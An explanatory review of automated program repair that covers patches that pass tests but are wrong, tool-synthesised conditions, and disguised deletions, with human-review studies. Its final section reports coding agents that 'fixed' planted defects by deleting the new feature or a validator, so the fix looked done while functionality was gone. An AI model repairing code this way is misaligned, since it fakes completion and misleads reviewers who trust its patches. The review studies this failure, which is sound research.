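# Which Errors in Automatically Generated Patches Human Reviewers Miss

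## What a plausible but wrong patch is, and when a reviewer has missed it

Automated program repair tools take a faulty program and produce a patch, a small change to the source code meant to remove the fault. Research groups have built such tools for more than a decade. Coding agents, in which a large language model reads and edits a project's files and runs commands, now do the same work. In both cases, the usual evidence that a patch works is that the project's tests pass. Each test runs the program on one chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Before a patch enters the project, a human reviewer, usually one of the project's programmers, reads it and accepts or rejects it.

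Patches are tested before they are reviewed. Those that fail a test rarely reach the reviewer, so most of the wrong patches a reviewer sees are ones the tests could not catch.

### How a repair tool uses tests

Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury (2022) describe the basic procedure in their survey. The tool starts from a faulty program and a set of tests (a test suite), at least one of which fails. The failing tests demonstrate the fault, and the passing tests cover behaviour that the patch should preserve. The tool ranks places in the code by how likely they are to contain the fault, for instance by finding lines that run much more often in failing tests than in passing ones. It then generates candidate changes at those places, runs the tests on each changed program, and stops at the first candidate that passes them all.

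A small function is enough to show what can go wrong. A shop charges a fee of 8 on small orders and a surcharge of 5 on heavy ones:

```
def shipping_fee(total, weight):
    fee = 0
    if total <= 50:
        fee = 8
    if weight > 20:
        fee = fee + 5
    return fee
```

An order of exactly 50 should not be charged the shipping fee of 8, though the weight surcharge applies to every order, including this one. The function wrongly charges the fee because its condition is "at most 50" instead of "below 50". The suite has three tests. For inputs of (total, weight), (50, 2) should return 0, (80, 2) should return 0, and (80, 25) should return 5. Only the first test fails. The correct patch changes "at most 50" to "below 50", and all three tests then pass.

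They also pass with each of these four patches, all of them wrong:

| Wrong patch | Input that exposes it | Fee returned | Fee intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the fee of 8 when the weight is 2 | (30, 2) | 0 | 8 |
| Change the limit to "at most 40" | (45, 2) | 0 | 8 |
| Delete the rule that sets the fee to 8 | (30, 2) | 0 | 8 |
| Return 0 at the end whenever the total is 50 | (50, 25) | 0 | 5 |

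These patches pass the test suite because no test checks for the fee of 8. With the correct patch applied, no test runs the line that sets that fee, so deleting the line changes no test result.

Real tools generate changes like these. Long and Rinard (2016) studied two such tools, SPR and Prophet, in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*. One template in these tools tightens an existing condition by also requiring some variable to differ from a value it had during the failing test. In the failing fee test, the total is 50 and the weight is 2. A tool that could put either variable into the template might add "and the total is not 50", which amounts to the correct patch, or "and the weight is not 2", which is the first wrong patch in the table. Both pass all three tests, so the reviewer sees whichever one the tool tries first.

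Long and Rinard also counted how often this choice arises, using a benchmark of 69 faults from eight large open-source programs. For 45 of the faults, the tools' search spaces contained no correct patch. For the others, the part of the space that the tools explored typically held hundreds to a thousand times more test-passing patches than correct ones. The ratio was only tens to one for the PHP interpreter, which had 8,471 tests, roughly ten times as many as any other program in the benchmark. These ratios come from the search tools of that period and are little guide to how often a language model goes wrong, but they show that a larger test suite rules out more wrong patches.

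Coding agents often begin without a failing test because nobody has yet written one for a newly reported problem. The agent, or a tool working alongside it, then derives a test from the report, and misreading the report can put the same error in both the test and the patch. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with two models that newer ones have since replaced. Among first-attempt patches that passed automatically generated tests, 50 of 229 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (21.8%) and 58 of 176 from GPT-4o (33.0%) failed tests that the experimenters had held back.

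### Plausible, correct and overfitting patches

A plausible patch passes all the tests it was checked against, whether or not it is correct. Plausibility therefore depends on the test suite. All five fee patches are plausible under the three tests above, but a fourth test could make some of them implausible.

A correct patch gives the intended behaviour on all valid inputs, including those that no test covers. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) defines it more briefly as a patch that "fixes and only fixes the bug". Researchers often start from the reference fix, the change that the project's developers made. *ComPass* (2026), a paper on automatic patch assessment, requires a correct patch to be equivalent in meaning to the developers' intended fix. Equivalent patches can have different text. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged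 correct differed in wording from what the developers had written. Researchers can look for differences that matter with differential testing, running two versions of a program on the same inputs and comparing what they do. For example, running the patched fee function and the correct one on (30, 2) exposes two of the four wrong patches.

An overfitting patch is a plausible patch that is wrong on inputs the tests do not cover. The term comes from machine learning and applies to all the errors discussed here. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues treated the tests that guide a repair as training data and judged the result on a second, independent suite. They applied two repair tools to 998 faulty student programs, each with two such suites, and found that the patches often broke behaviour that the first suite tested only lightly. The students' own fixes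 also overfitted.

*Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) splits overfitting into two kinds. An incomplete fix leaves the program wrong on some of the inputs it handled wrongly before the patch, and a regression breaks inputs it handled correctly. In the fee function, the inputs handled wrongly before the patch are the orders of exactly 50, whatever their weight. Lowering the limit to 40 or deleting the rule fixes all of these orders but breaks cheaper ones, so both patches cause only regressions. Returning 0 whenever the total is 50 breaks nothing that worked, but it is an incomplete fix because the fee for (50, 25), which was 13 and should be 5, is now 0. The patch that tests for a weight of 2 has both faults, since it drops the fee on (30, 2) and still charges 8 on (50, 10).

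The patch that returns 0 at the end also acts in a different place from the others. The root cause, the fault that produces the failure, is the comparison with 50. This patch instead acts on the function's return value, the only place where the failure shows.

More tests would help, and two would be enough in the fee example. Expecting 8 for (49, 2) eliminates the first three wrong patches, and expecting 5 for (50, 25) eliminates the last. But somebody has to supply those expected results. Yu and colleagues explain that test-generation tools typically record whatever the program currently does, and here the program is faulty. A test generated for (50, 10) would expect a fee of 8, which is the error the patch should remove. When they gave generated tests to the repair tool Nopol, regressions became less of a problem for 16 of the 19 bugs where they had occurred, but incomplete fixing hardly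 improved.

Even the claim that a patch passes its tests can be false. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the published results of GenProg, an early repair tool. For 37 of the 55 bugs that its developers had counted as repaired, none of the patches produced the right output on the tests' own inputs. Some test scripts had checked only that the program finished without reporting an error.

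Overfitting persists in newer tools. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 832 Java bugs to three models released in 2025 (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1) and inspected 812 of the repairs by hand. They judged 72.7% of the inspected repairs faulty, and 16.4% of the faulty ones passed every test the developers had written. The errors included wrong boundary checks, needless extra conditions and special cases tailored to the failing test, and each of these has a counterpart in the fee table.

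### When a reviewer has missed a wrong patch

A reviewer misses a wrong patch when they judge it correct. The miss rate, *m*, is the share of judgments on wrong patches in which the reviewer calls the patch correct. The false rejection rate, *f*, is the share of judgments on correct patches in which the reviewer calls the patch wrong. Both rates count judgments, not patches, so if five people review the same wrong patch and two approve it, that counts as two misses in five judgments.

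Either rate assumes that someone has already decided which patches are wrong. Researchers disagree about who should decide, and some patches remain unclassified. *EviACT* (2026), which presents a repair agent, examined 100 of the agent's patches that passed the tests and found 78 correct and 12 overfitting. It could not classify the other 10 because neither the bug report nor the tests established what the program should do.

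A miss also differs from adoption, which means choosing a patch for use. Some experiments required participants to pick one patch from a set even when every patch was wrong. A participant who picked the least bad patch did not necessarily judge it correct, so adoption figures from these experiments are not miss rates.

What a project ultimately cares about is how many of the patches it accepts are wrong. That depends on *m* and *f*, and also on *p*, the share of wrong patches among those submitted for review:

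share of accepted patches that are wrong = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

*pm* is the share of all patches that are wrong and accepted, and (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) is the share that are correct and accepted. An example with invented numbers has 100 patches, with *p* = 0.6, *m* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.75.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Correct patches | 10 | 30 | 40 |
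| All patches | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Six of the 16 accepted patches are wrong, or 37.5%. The reviewer misses only 10% of the wrong patches but also rejects three quarters of the correct ones, so the misses make up a large share of the few acceptances. If *f* fell to 0.25 and nothing else changed, the reviewer would accept 30 correct patches alongside the same 6 wrong ones, and the share would drop to about 17%. A reviewer who rejected everything would never miss a wrong patch but would be useless. A miss rate therefore means little without the false rejection rate, and Wu and colleagues ask evaluators to publish both kinds of error and the number of undecided cases.

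The value of *p* varies widely between sources of patches. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of plausible patches from ten older repair tools, in which 690 of 819 were overfitting, and another from RepairLLaMA, a tool built on a language model, in which 107 of 170 were. In the *EviACT* audit, 12 of the 90 patches that the team could classify were wrong. If the invented reviewer above judged all three collections with the same skill, about 68%, 40% and 6% of the accepted patches would be wrong, respectively.

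Williams and colleagues measured the quantities in the formula for detectors, which are programs that sort patches automatically. They used 798 patches from the older tools, 671 of them overfitting. A detector called Invalidator rejected only 8% of the correct patches but accepted 65% of the overfitting ones, and 79% of the patches it accepted were wrong. LLM4PatchCorrect, which uses a language model, was much stricter. It accepted 13% of the overfitting patches and rejected 55% of the correct ones, and 60% of the patches it accepted were still wrong.

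## Conditions and boundaries that are right only for the tested inputs

A condition is an expression that is true or false, such as "the total is at most 50", and determines which code, if any, the program runs next. Three of the four wrong fee patches have a faulty condition: one tests the weight although only the total matters, one sets the limit at 40, and one checks whether the total is exactly 50.

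Reviewers can expect many patches like these, because programmers often get conditions wrong and repair tools can easily change them. *Nopol* (Xuan, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) cites a count from seven Java projects in which up to 18.6% of bug fixes changed a faulty condition.

### How a tool builds a condition

Nopol is a tool that repairs only conditions. The fee function illustrates its method if we add a fourth test, in which (30, 10) should return 8. The faulty function already passes this test.

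Nopol takes a suspicious condition, here "the total is at most 50", and runs the failing test twice, once with the condition forced to be true and once with it forced to be false. The test on (50, 2) still fails when the condition is true and passes when it is false, so the new condition must be false for that input. For the passing tests, Nopol keeps the condition's existing value, which is false for (80, 2) and (80, 25) and true for (30, 10).

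Nopol then records what each variable held when the program reached the condition. It adds the constants 0, 1 and −1 and some facts about objects, such as the length of a piece of text. A solver, a program that searches for an expression satisfying given constraints, looks for a condition that is false for the first three inputs and true for (30, 10). It tries single comparisons before longer expressions, but nothing in the procedure favours a relevant variable over an irrelevant one. Many conditions fit the four tests, including these:

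| Charge the fee of 8 when | Input that exposes the error | Fee returned | Fee intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| the total is below 50 (correct) | none | | |
| the total is below 40 | (45, 2) | 0 | 8 |
| the total is 30 | (20, 2) | 0 | 8 |
| the weight is 10 | (80, 10) | 8 | 0 |

Nopol can also put a condition around a statement that had none. It skips the statement during the failing test, and if the test then passes, Nopol looks for a condition under which to skip the statement. Across both kinds of repair, Nopol patched 17 of 22 real bugs, and Xuan and colleagues judged 13 of the patches correct. Five of those 13 were correct only after the researchers had written extra tests.

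SPR, one of the two search tools that produced far more plausible patches than correct ones, has a smaller set of conditions to choose from. In correct and incorrect patches alike, most of these conditions compare a variable with a value it held during a test, as in the fee example. Long and Rinard explain in *Staged Program Repair with Condition Synthesis* (2015) that SPR can loosen an existing condition as well as tighten it. SPR counts how many of the situations recorded during the tests each new condition handles correctly, then runs the whole test suite on the 20 conditions with the highest counts.

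Prophet searches the same patches in a different order, which it chooses using a statistical model of fixes that programmers made in other projects (Long and Rinard, *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code*, 2016). To save time, Prophet ranks a new condition by the variable it tests, before choosing the constant. The search often finds several plausible patches that each test a different variable, so the choice of variable matters. Prophet's search space contained a correct patch for 19 bugs, and the first plausible patch was correct for 15 of them. When Long and Rinard removed the part of the model that describes how a program uses its variables, the number fell to 10.

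In *Precise Condition Synthesis for Program Repair* (2016), Xiong, Wang and colleagues also tried to make the choice of constant less arbitrary. Their main example is a Java function that computes the least common multiple of two integers. The result should never be negative, but taking the absolute value of Java's smallest integer, −2,147,483,648, returns the same negative number because it has no positive counterpart. The function should raise an error in that case. Only two tests reach this code. One checks that the inputs 1 and 50 give 50, and the other checks that the smallest integer and 1 raise the error.

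A repair tool needs a condition for raising an error that is false in the test where the result is 50 and true in the other test. The correct condition is "the result is the smallest integer". "The second number is 1" also fits both tests, but it would wrongly raise an error for 7 and 1. "The result is not 50" fits them too, but it would raise an error for nearly every pair of numbers.

The researchers' tool, ACS, gives priority to variables that the program computed late, in this case the result rather than the two inputs. It then searches public code for the comparisons programmers usually make with similarly named variables. It also leaves out "not equal" conditions, because a developer is unlikely to have overlooked almost every possible input. On 224 bugs from four Java projects, ACS produced 23 plausible patches, of which 17 were correct. According to Xiong and colleagues, 5 of Nopol's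 35 patches on the same projects were correct.

Better ranking means fewer wrong patches for the reviewer, but those that remain may be harder to spot because Prophet and ACS both select for code that resembles what programmers normally write. Neither study tested this on reviewers.

### Why the wrong condition looks reasonable

A condition on a tested value looks like a special case, and correct programs contain many special cases. Of ACS's 17 correct patches, 15 check for a special case and then return a value or raise an error, so a reviewer can't reject a patch just because it singles out one value.

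Nopol produced a wrong patch of this kind for Apache Commons Math, a Java library. The faulty function searches for two points on either side of a root, and the developers repaired it by changing "at least zero" to "above zero" in one comparison. Nopol instead made a statement depend on whether the variable `b` equals −1. Xuan and colleagues trace the −1 to a test input that always had that value when the faulty code ran. Programmers often use −1 to mean "not found" or "not set", so a reviewer who doesn't know the function could easily mistake the check for a sensible precaution.

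An irrelevant variable is hard to notice if it has a plausible name and usually changes together with the right one. Apache Commons Lang, another Java library, has a routine that puts a backslash before certain characters. The developers' patch makes one of these backslashes depend on a setting called `escapeForwardSlash`, while Nopol's patch uses `escapeSingleQuote`. The two patches behave the same if every caller turns both settings on or both off, so a test that does this gives the same result for either patch. Xuan and colleagues counted Nopol's patch as correct, along with a stopwatch patch whose condition compares a time with a status code.

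A patch can check the right variable with a sensible comparison but use the wrong limit. Xiong and colleagues give the example of the conditions "a is above 1" and "a is above 2". If both pass the tests, none of the earlier ranking methods they examined could tell which was better. A reviewer can't tell either without a source outside the code that specifies the limit, such as a written requirement or a file format definition.

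An odd-looking condition can still be correct. One function in Commons Math wrongly refused an input of 0, and the developers changed its check from "n is at most 0" to "n is below 0". Nopol kept the old check and put a second one, "n is not 0", inside it. Together the two checks have the same effect as the developers' version, but a reviewer who distrusts roundabout code might well reject the patch.

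### Choosing among five plausible patches

Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, watched developers work with patches of this kind. They recruited 12 people from MIT's computer science doctoral programme, all with at least four years of programming experience and at least one year of C or C++. Eight participants counted as experts in the study because they rated themselves expert on enough of the 42 C concepts in a survey.

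Each participant tried to repair two bugs in unfamiliar C programs. Six participants received five patches from Prophet for each bug, one of them correct. The other six received only the exact line that contained the fault. Eight people had 40 minutes per bug, and four had 20 or 25 minutes. The researchers reminded the patch group that all the patches passed the tests but could still be wrong. They did not tell the group that each set included a correct patch.

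One bug was in libtiff, a library for reading TIFF images. A TIFF file can store an image in strips and record the size of each. When the recorded sizes look wrong, libtiff estimates them instead. For uncompressed images, it treated a difference between the first two strips' recorded sizes as a sign that they were wrong. But if an image has only two strips, the second is the last and may be shorter. The developers changed the condition from "more than 1 strip" to "more than 2 strips". Prophet's correct patch kept "more than 1" and added "and the number of strips is not 2", which is equivalent for whole numbers.

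The other bug was in `substr_compare`, a PHP function that compares part of one string with another, up to a given length. If that length ran past the end of the first string, a branch shortened the length, so a string could count as equal to a longer one that began with it. The developers deleted the branch, and Prophet's correct patch disabled it by adding a condition that is always false.

| Program | Patch | What the patch did | Correct? |
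|---|---|---|---|
| libtiff | 1 | Removed the branch by adding "false" | No |
| libtiff | 2 | Moved the limit on the number of strips from 1 to 2 | Yes |
| libtiff | 3 | Removed the branch by adding a condition that can never hold | No |
| libtiff | 4 | Added a condition on the variable `diroutoforderwarning` | No |
| libtiff | 5 | Added a condition on the variable `fix` | No |
| PHP | 1 | Added a condition on the variable `offset` | No |
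| PHP | 2 | Added a condition on the variable `cmp_len` | No |
| PHP | 3 | Removed the branch by adding "false" | Yes |
| PHP | 4 | Added a condition on the variable `cs` | No |
| PHP | 5 | Added a condition on the variable `ht` | No |

The last PHP patch added "and `ht` is not 4" to the branch. The correct libtiff patch also excludes a single value of a single variable, so reviewers can't spot the error from the condition's form alone. In PHP's source code at the time, `ht` held the number of arguments in the call, so the patch stops the shortening only when a call has exactly four arguments. A call with a fifth argument, which controls whether capital letters matter, still goes wrong. The number of arguments shouldn't affect how the comparison works, but it isn't clear from the name `ht` that the variable holds that number. One participant's screen recording shows them searching the entire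 source file for `ht`.

In the study's listing, the patch tests `cmp_len` before the variable has a meaningful value, because the function calculates it on the line after the branch. A reviewer would have to read past the changed line to see this flaw.

The six people with patches made 12 submissions:

| Time per bug | Supplied patch, unchanged | Supplied patch, modified | Own patch |
|---|---|---|---|
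| 40 minutes (4 people) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 20 or 25 minutes (2 people) | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Most participants who used a supplied patch took a wrong one, although Cambronero and colleagues do not give the exact number. The single modification replaced a "not equal" sign with "less than". In five of the 12 cases, the participant chose a patch that passed the tests and neither changed it nor tried another. The group with patches submitted about as many correct repairs as the group without them and was no faster.

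Picking at random from five patches would also give a wrong one four times in five. Seven or eight choices are too few to show whether the participants did better or worse than chance. The choices also count as adoptions, so they can't be used to calculate a miss rate. The four participants who wrote their own repairs did not use a correct patch that was available, but the results do not show whether they had examined and rejected it.

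On average, the participants spent 21% of the time allowed for each bug looking at the supplied patches, and another 7.5% searching for the variables that the patches used. They spent the rest mainly on the original code, the tests and the background material. Some participants placed patches side by side to compare them, while others switched between files. Many of the patches differed in only one condition.

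Two of the patches, libtiff's patch 1 and PHP's patch 3, removed a branch by adding "false". Participants spent an average of 3.13% of their time on each, or about 75 seconds out of 40 minutes. Cambronero and colleagues conclude that the participants avoided large changes, and that this hurt them on the PHP bug, where removing the branch was correct. However, the difference is small, since each of the five patches would have received 4.2% if participants had divided the 21% of their time spent on patches equally.

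The experiment's conditions also limit how far its results apply. The participants could not use debugging tools, which would have let them stop the program and see what `ht` contained. Developers who knew libtiff or PHP might have recognised the correct patch quickly. A project's reviewer usually has that knowledge, though a newcomer or contractor may not. The participants also chose among five patches, while reviewers more often have to accept or reject a single one.

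### Wrong limits and wrong variables in ordinary code

Experiments on general code review have larger samples, but they used errors in ordinary code that researchers had altered or selected, not errors in machine-generated repairs. They can suggest how easily reviewers notice a wrong limit or variable, but not how reviewers react to a patch that comes from a tool and passes its tests.

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a Java change spread over five files. The participants did not know that it contained two planted errors. One was a wrong limit in a function that sets discounts. According to the comment above the function, customers at levels 2 to 4 get a 10% discount, but the condition requires a level above 2, so customers at level 2 get no discount. The other was a missing `break`, the statement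 that ends one case in a list of alternatives. Without it, the program calculates the shipping cost for the United Kingdom and then also applies the surcharge meant for unlisted countries.

Half the participants saw the wrong limit in the first file and the missing `break` in the last, and the others saw them the other way round. The groups were not exactly equal in size:

| Planted error | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file | Found overall |
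|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong limit | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 52 of 106 (49%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 50 of 106 (47%) |

About half the participants missed the wrong limit, even though the comment a few lines above it stated the right one. Many patches have no such comment, so their reviewers have to find the right limit elsewhere. The true detection rate may be somewhat lower than 49%, because the researchers excluded people who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the review. Neither Java experience nor code review experience predicted who would find the wrong limit.

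On the other hand, someone reviewing a bug fix knows where the fault was supposed to be and may look at a changed condition more closely than these participants, who had five whole files to read and no reason to suspect that line. Passing tests could have the opposite effect by making a reviewer less suspicious. The experiment included no tests, so it can't show which effect is stronger.

The order of the files clearly affected whether participants found the wrong limit, but for the missing `break` the difference was small enough to be chance. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, yet 73% believed that position had not affected whether they found the wrong limit. File order matters little for a typical Nopol or Prophet patch, which changes one condition in one file. It could matter more for coding agents, whose changes often span several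 files. *Does Order Matter?*, a 2026 study, points out that the earlier research had shown where reviewers' attention goes, but not whether the files at the end are more likely to need bug fixes later.

In a 2023 study by Huber, Paltenghi and Pradel, *Where to Look When Repairing Code?*, developers focused heavily on operators, the comparison and arithmetic symbols where these errors occur. The 27 developers repaired short Java programs, each with one faulty line. The editor highlighted that line, described what the program should do, and blurred all the code except the few words around the cursor, so the researchers could measure where people looked. The developers gave 37% of their attention to the faulty line and the rest to the code around it. Even so, only 67% of their attempts produced a correct repair. Writing a repair differs from reviewing one, but the result suggests that finding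 the right line is only part of the difficulty.

The closest evidence on wrong variables comes from *Are Neural Bug Detectors Comparable to Software Developers on Variable Misuse Bugs?* (2022). Richter, Haltermann and colleagues asked more than 100 developers to find places in unfamiliar code where the programmer had used the wrong variable. They compared the answers with those of two neural bug detectors, programs that learn to recognise such errors from millions of examples. Judged by their majority answer for each piece of code, the developers did slightly better than the detectors, and one detector raised more false alarms than the developers did.

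Most patches get a weaker review than a majority vote of several people, so a single developer would probably miss more. The errors may also have been easier to see than those in a synthesised condition. When a programmer writes the wrong variable by accident, the surrounding code often shows which one belongs there. A condition on `ht` is new, so there is no earlier version to indicate what it should have tested. Richter and colleagues also found that the developers and the detectors largely caught the same bugs. A reviewer who runs such a detector on a patch may therefore get less help than its accuracy suggests, because it tends to miss the errors that people miss.

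## Deleted and disabled functionality

The remaining wrong fee patch deletes the rule that sets the fee to 8, and it passes because no test expects that fee.

### Why a deletion passes the tests

Sometimes the fault is a check that triggers when it shouldn't. libtiff once had a faulty check for integer overflow, which happens when a number becomes too large for the memory that holds it. One test used a valid input that triggered the check, and no test used an input that should have triggered it, so a patch could pass the tests by removing the check. Qi and colleagues point out that the patches that did this reintroduced a security hole from an earlier version of libtiff that let remote attackers run their own code.

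A deletion can also prevent a crash by removing the operation that crashes. For example, a Java program raises a `NullPointerException` when it tries to use an object that has no value, so deleting the line that uses the object prevents the exception. Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues (2020) ran jKali, a tool that can only remove code, on failures from real Java projects in *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair*. It found plausible patches for 9 of 124 crashes with this exception, but for only 1 of 241 crashes with an `IllegalStateException`, which signals a call at the wrong time. Deleting the wrong call is rarely enough to fix the second kind of crash, because the right call usually has to replace it.

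In other cases the deletion stops the test from checking anything. One test checked an object's `priority` property only if the object had one, and crashed while converting the value to another type. jKali deleted the line that stored the priority, so the test skipped its check and passed.

### Deletions that remove no text

A patch can disable code and still leave it in the file. Either of these changes to the fee function passes all three tests:

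```
    if total <= 50 and False:
        fee = 8
```

```
    if total <= 50:
        return fee
```

The first edit makes the condition false for every order. The second, inserted before the original rule, returns before the rest of the function runs, so shipping an order of (30, 25) costs nothing instead of 13. A patch can similarly disable a loop by setting its limit to 0, so the body never runs.

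SPR and Prophet often disable a branch by adding `&& !(1)` to its condition, which makes the condition always false because 1 stands for true in C. Code review tools normally mark deleted lines clearly, but when a branch is disabled they mark only the edited condition, so the code that no longer runs looks unchanged.

### Kali, a tool that only removes code

GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE, can delete a statement or copy one from elsewhere in the program. GenProg searches by varying and combining promising candidates, RSRepair tries candidates at random, and AE works through them in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues checked which of the patches these tools had produced were correct and which were equivalent to a single deletion, which they defined as removing one statement or block, or inserting one return or exit.

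| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Plausible and equivalent to a single deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

About 90% of the plausible patches had the same effect as deleting code, although many looked more complicated. Replacing a check with an unrelated statement, for example, still removes the check. Other patches left gzip unable to decompress ordinary files, or stopped a program from releasing memory it had finished using.

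Qi and colleagues then built Kali to test how well a tool could do with deletions alone. Given a suspicious statement, Kali tries forcing a condition to be true or false, inserting a return, or removing the statement. On the 105 bugs in GenProg's benchmark, Kali found plausible patches for 27 and correct ones for 3. AE and GenProg, which use more elaborate searches, did no better. AE had the same totals as Kali, and GenProg found plausible patches for 18 bugs and correct ones for 2.

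The researchers corrected the faulty test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced no patches.

For 13 of the 24 bugs where Kali found only wrong patches, its patch changed the same line as the developers' repair. Qi and colleagues suggest using such patches as debugging clues. These patches could also mislead a reviewer who checks where a patch changes the code but not what it removes.

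### What a successful removal reveals about the tests

Ginelli and colleagues began with 14,132 failed builds (a build automatically compiles and tests a project after each change). They kept the 1,918 that they could reproduce and that had exactly one failing or crashing test. jKali found plausible patches for only 52 of these, or 2.7%, compared with Kali's 26% on the GenProg benchmark. The researchers think the earlier benchmarks were small and selective, which made removal patches look more common than they are.

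For each of the 52 builds, they worked out why the removal had passed:

| Reason | Builds |
|---|---|
| The removal was correct | 2 |
| The tests checked too little | 24 |
| A test was itself wrong | 9 |
| The removal stopped a test's check from running | 6 |
| The test passed or failed unpredictably | 11 |

In one of the nine builds with a wrong test, a developer had changed the program to trim its output but had not updated the test. jKali deleted the trimming, which undid the developer's change. In the 11 cases with unpredictable tests, the patch did not affect the test result, and some patches only changed whether the program wrote a log message. For three of these builds, jKali found pairs of patches that changed the program in opposite ways and both passed.

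A plausible removal is therefore a good reason to inspect the tests. The developers repaired 19 of the 52 builds by changing a test or its data. In another six they removed code or undid a recent change, so a deletion was sometimes the right kind of repair even when jKali chose the wrong one. jKali's patches were a less reliable guide than Kali's to where the repair belonged. In 8 of the 14 builds where the developers changed the program and the researchers could compare the two repairs, jKali changed a completely different place.

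### Forbidding deletions

Tan, Yoshida and colleagues (2016), in *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair*, looked for features that wrong patches from GenProg and SPR shared and correct patches almost never had. They turned these features into seven forbidden edits, or anti-patterns:

| Forbidden edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Delete a return, an exit, an assertion or an error call | Remove the call that stops a program after it reports an invalid image file |
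| Delete an `if`, a `switch` or a loop | Remove a check on whether a function call succeeded |
| Delete the only statement in a block | Remove the line that sets a failure code |
| Delete an assignment that a later `if` uses | Remove the line that records whether an estimate failed |
| Delete the update of a loop counter | Remove the line that would eventually end the loop |
| Insert an early return or jump | Return just before a call that reports an error |
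| Insert a condition that is always true or always false | Add `&& !(1)` |

Different tools remove functionality in different ways. Of GenProg's 50 wrong patches, 14 deleted an `if` statement and none added a condition that was always true or always false. SPR added an always-false condition in 11 of its 28 wrong patches.

Tan and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of removing GenProg's ability to delete statements. The tool could still insert return statements, and some of the resulting patches skipped many lines of code. Enforcing all seven rules left more functionality intact.

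With the rules in place, SPR's output for bugs in four programs fell from 87 patches to 54, and all 33 removed patches were wrong. *Anti patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools* reports a similar drop for a Java version of GenProg, from 67 plausible patches to 29 across 14 bugs. The rules save reviewers some work, but they rarely replace a wrong patch with a correct one. Across all the programs Tan and colleagues tested, GenProg ended with a wrong patch for 73 bugs without the rules and 70 with them. It also lost one of its three correct patches, the one for PHP's `substr_compare`, because the correct repair deletes an `if` statement.

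### Whether reviewers notice

A visible deletion should be one of the easier errors to reject, because the reviewer can see which code was removed and ask whether anything needed it. The experiments are consistent with this but fall well short of proving it.

In the experiment by Cambronero and colleagues, participants spent slightly less time on the two patches that removed a branch, one wrong and one right, possibly because they distrust deletions in general. But both patches used the `!(1)` form, so participants may have passed over them just because the code looked strange.

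Cambronero and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people ranked patches by acceptability. GenProg's patches ranked below those of PAR, a tool that uses templates based on human repairs, while there was no clear difference between PAR's patches and human ones. GenProg's many deletions may have lowered its ranking. But the experiment did not assess whether the patches were correct, so it can't show that people recognised the incorrect ones.

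Fry, Landau and Weimer (2012), in *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability*, tested more than 150 people on 40 patches for 32 real bugs, asking what the code did and how easy it would be to maintain. Machine-generated patches came out slightly less maintainable than human ones, but more maintainable when they included automatically written documentation. Qi and colleagues object that the study's GenProg patches were wrong, and that the study doesn't indicate whether any participant thought so. Because the questions were about maintenance, the study doesn't measure how often reviewers miss errors, but it does suggest how a bad deletion might get through. Code with a feature missing is shorter, and a reader can follow it without asking what it used to do.

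Even a visible deletion can have effects that aren't clear from the deleted line alone. One jKali patch removed `return false` from a method that compares two objects, so any two objects counted as equal. A reviewer who read the whole method would probably catch this. The deletion of the `priority` line is harder to judge because it affects only other code that uses the value.

The disguised forms probably also differ in how easy they are to notice. Programmers have little reason to write `&& !(1)`, so reviewers should find it suspicious. With an impossible condition made from real variables, they have to work out that it can never be true. A conditional early return may look entirely normal, since programmers often write such guards. One wrong SPR patch for PHP added `if ((type != 0)) return;` just before a call that reports an error, and a reviewer would need to know what `type` means to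 decide whether the error should still be reported. None of these experiments compared open deletions with disguised ones, so this ordering is a guess.

### Coding agents that remove features

The problem persists in newer tools. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, gave a coding agent 25 pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review). Each added a small feature with at least one planted defect, usually a breach of the project's rules. Three Claude models worked on every pull request five times, with instructions to fix any problems the pull request introduced. The agent often did so by deleting the new feature.

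Wynter also tried giving the agent findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker, with and without a warning when a new file had disappeared. Each figure below is the number of runs, out of 125, in which the agent removed the feature:

| Model | No checker | Findings only | Findings and deletion warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

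Without the checker, Fable removed the most features, and it also deleted the feature in 5 of 25 runs on pull requests that had no defect. Its repair rate was 45%, but it would have scored 80% if the only criterion had been whether the defect was gone.

Wynter's company sells CodeAssure, so the last two columns call for more caution than the first. The agent also could not compile code or run tests, so these deletions are not plausible patches in the strict sense. Tests of the new features might have prevented some of them.

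The automatic scoring checked for missing or emptied files, so it accepted 21 Python repairs that kept the file but removed what the pull request had added to it. In these cases, a validator (code that checks incoming data) relied on a part of the project that the rules put off limits. Deleting the validator satisfied the rule but left the data unchecked. An inspection specifically for missing features found these cases.

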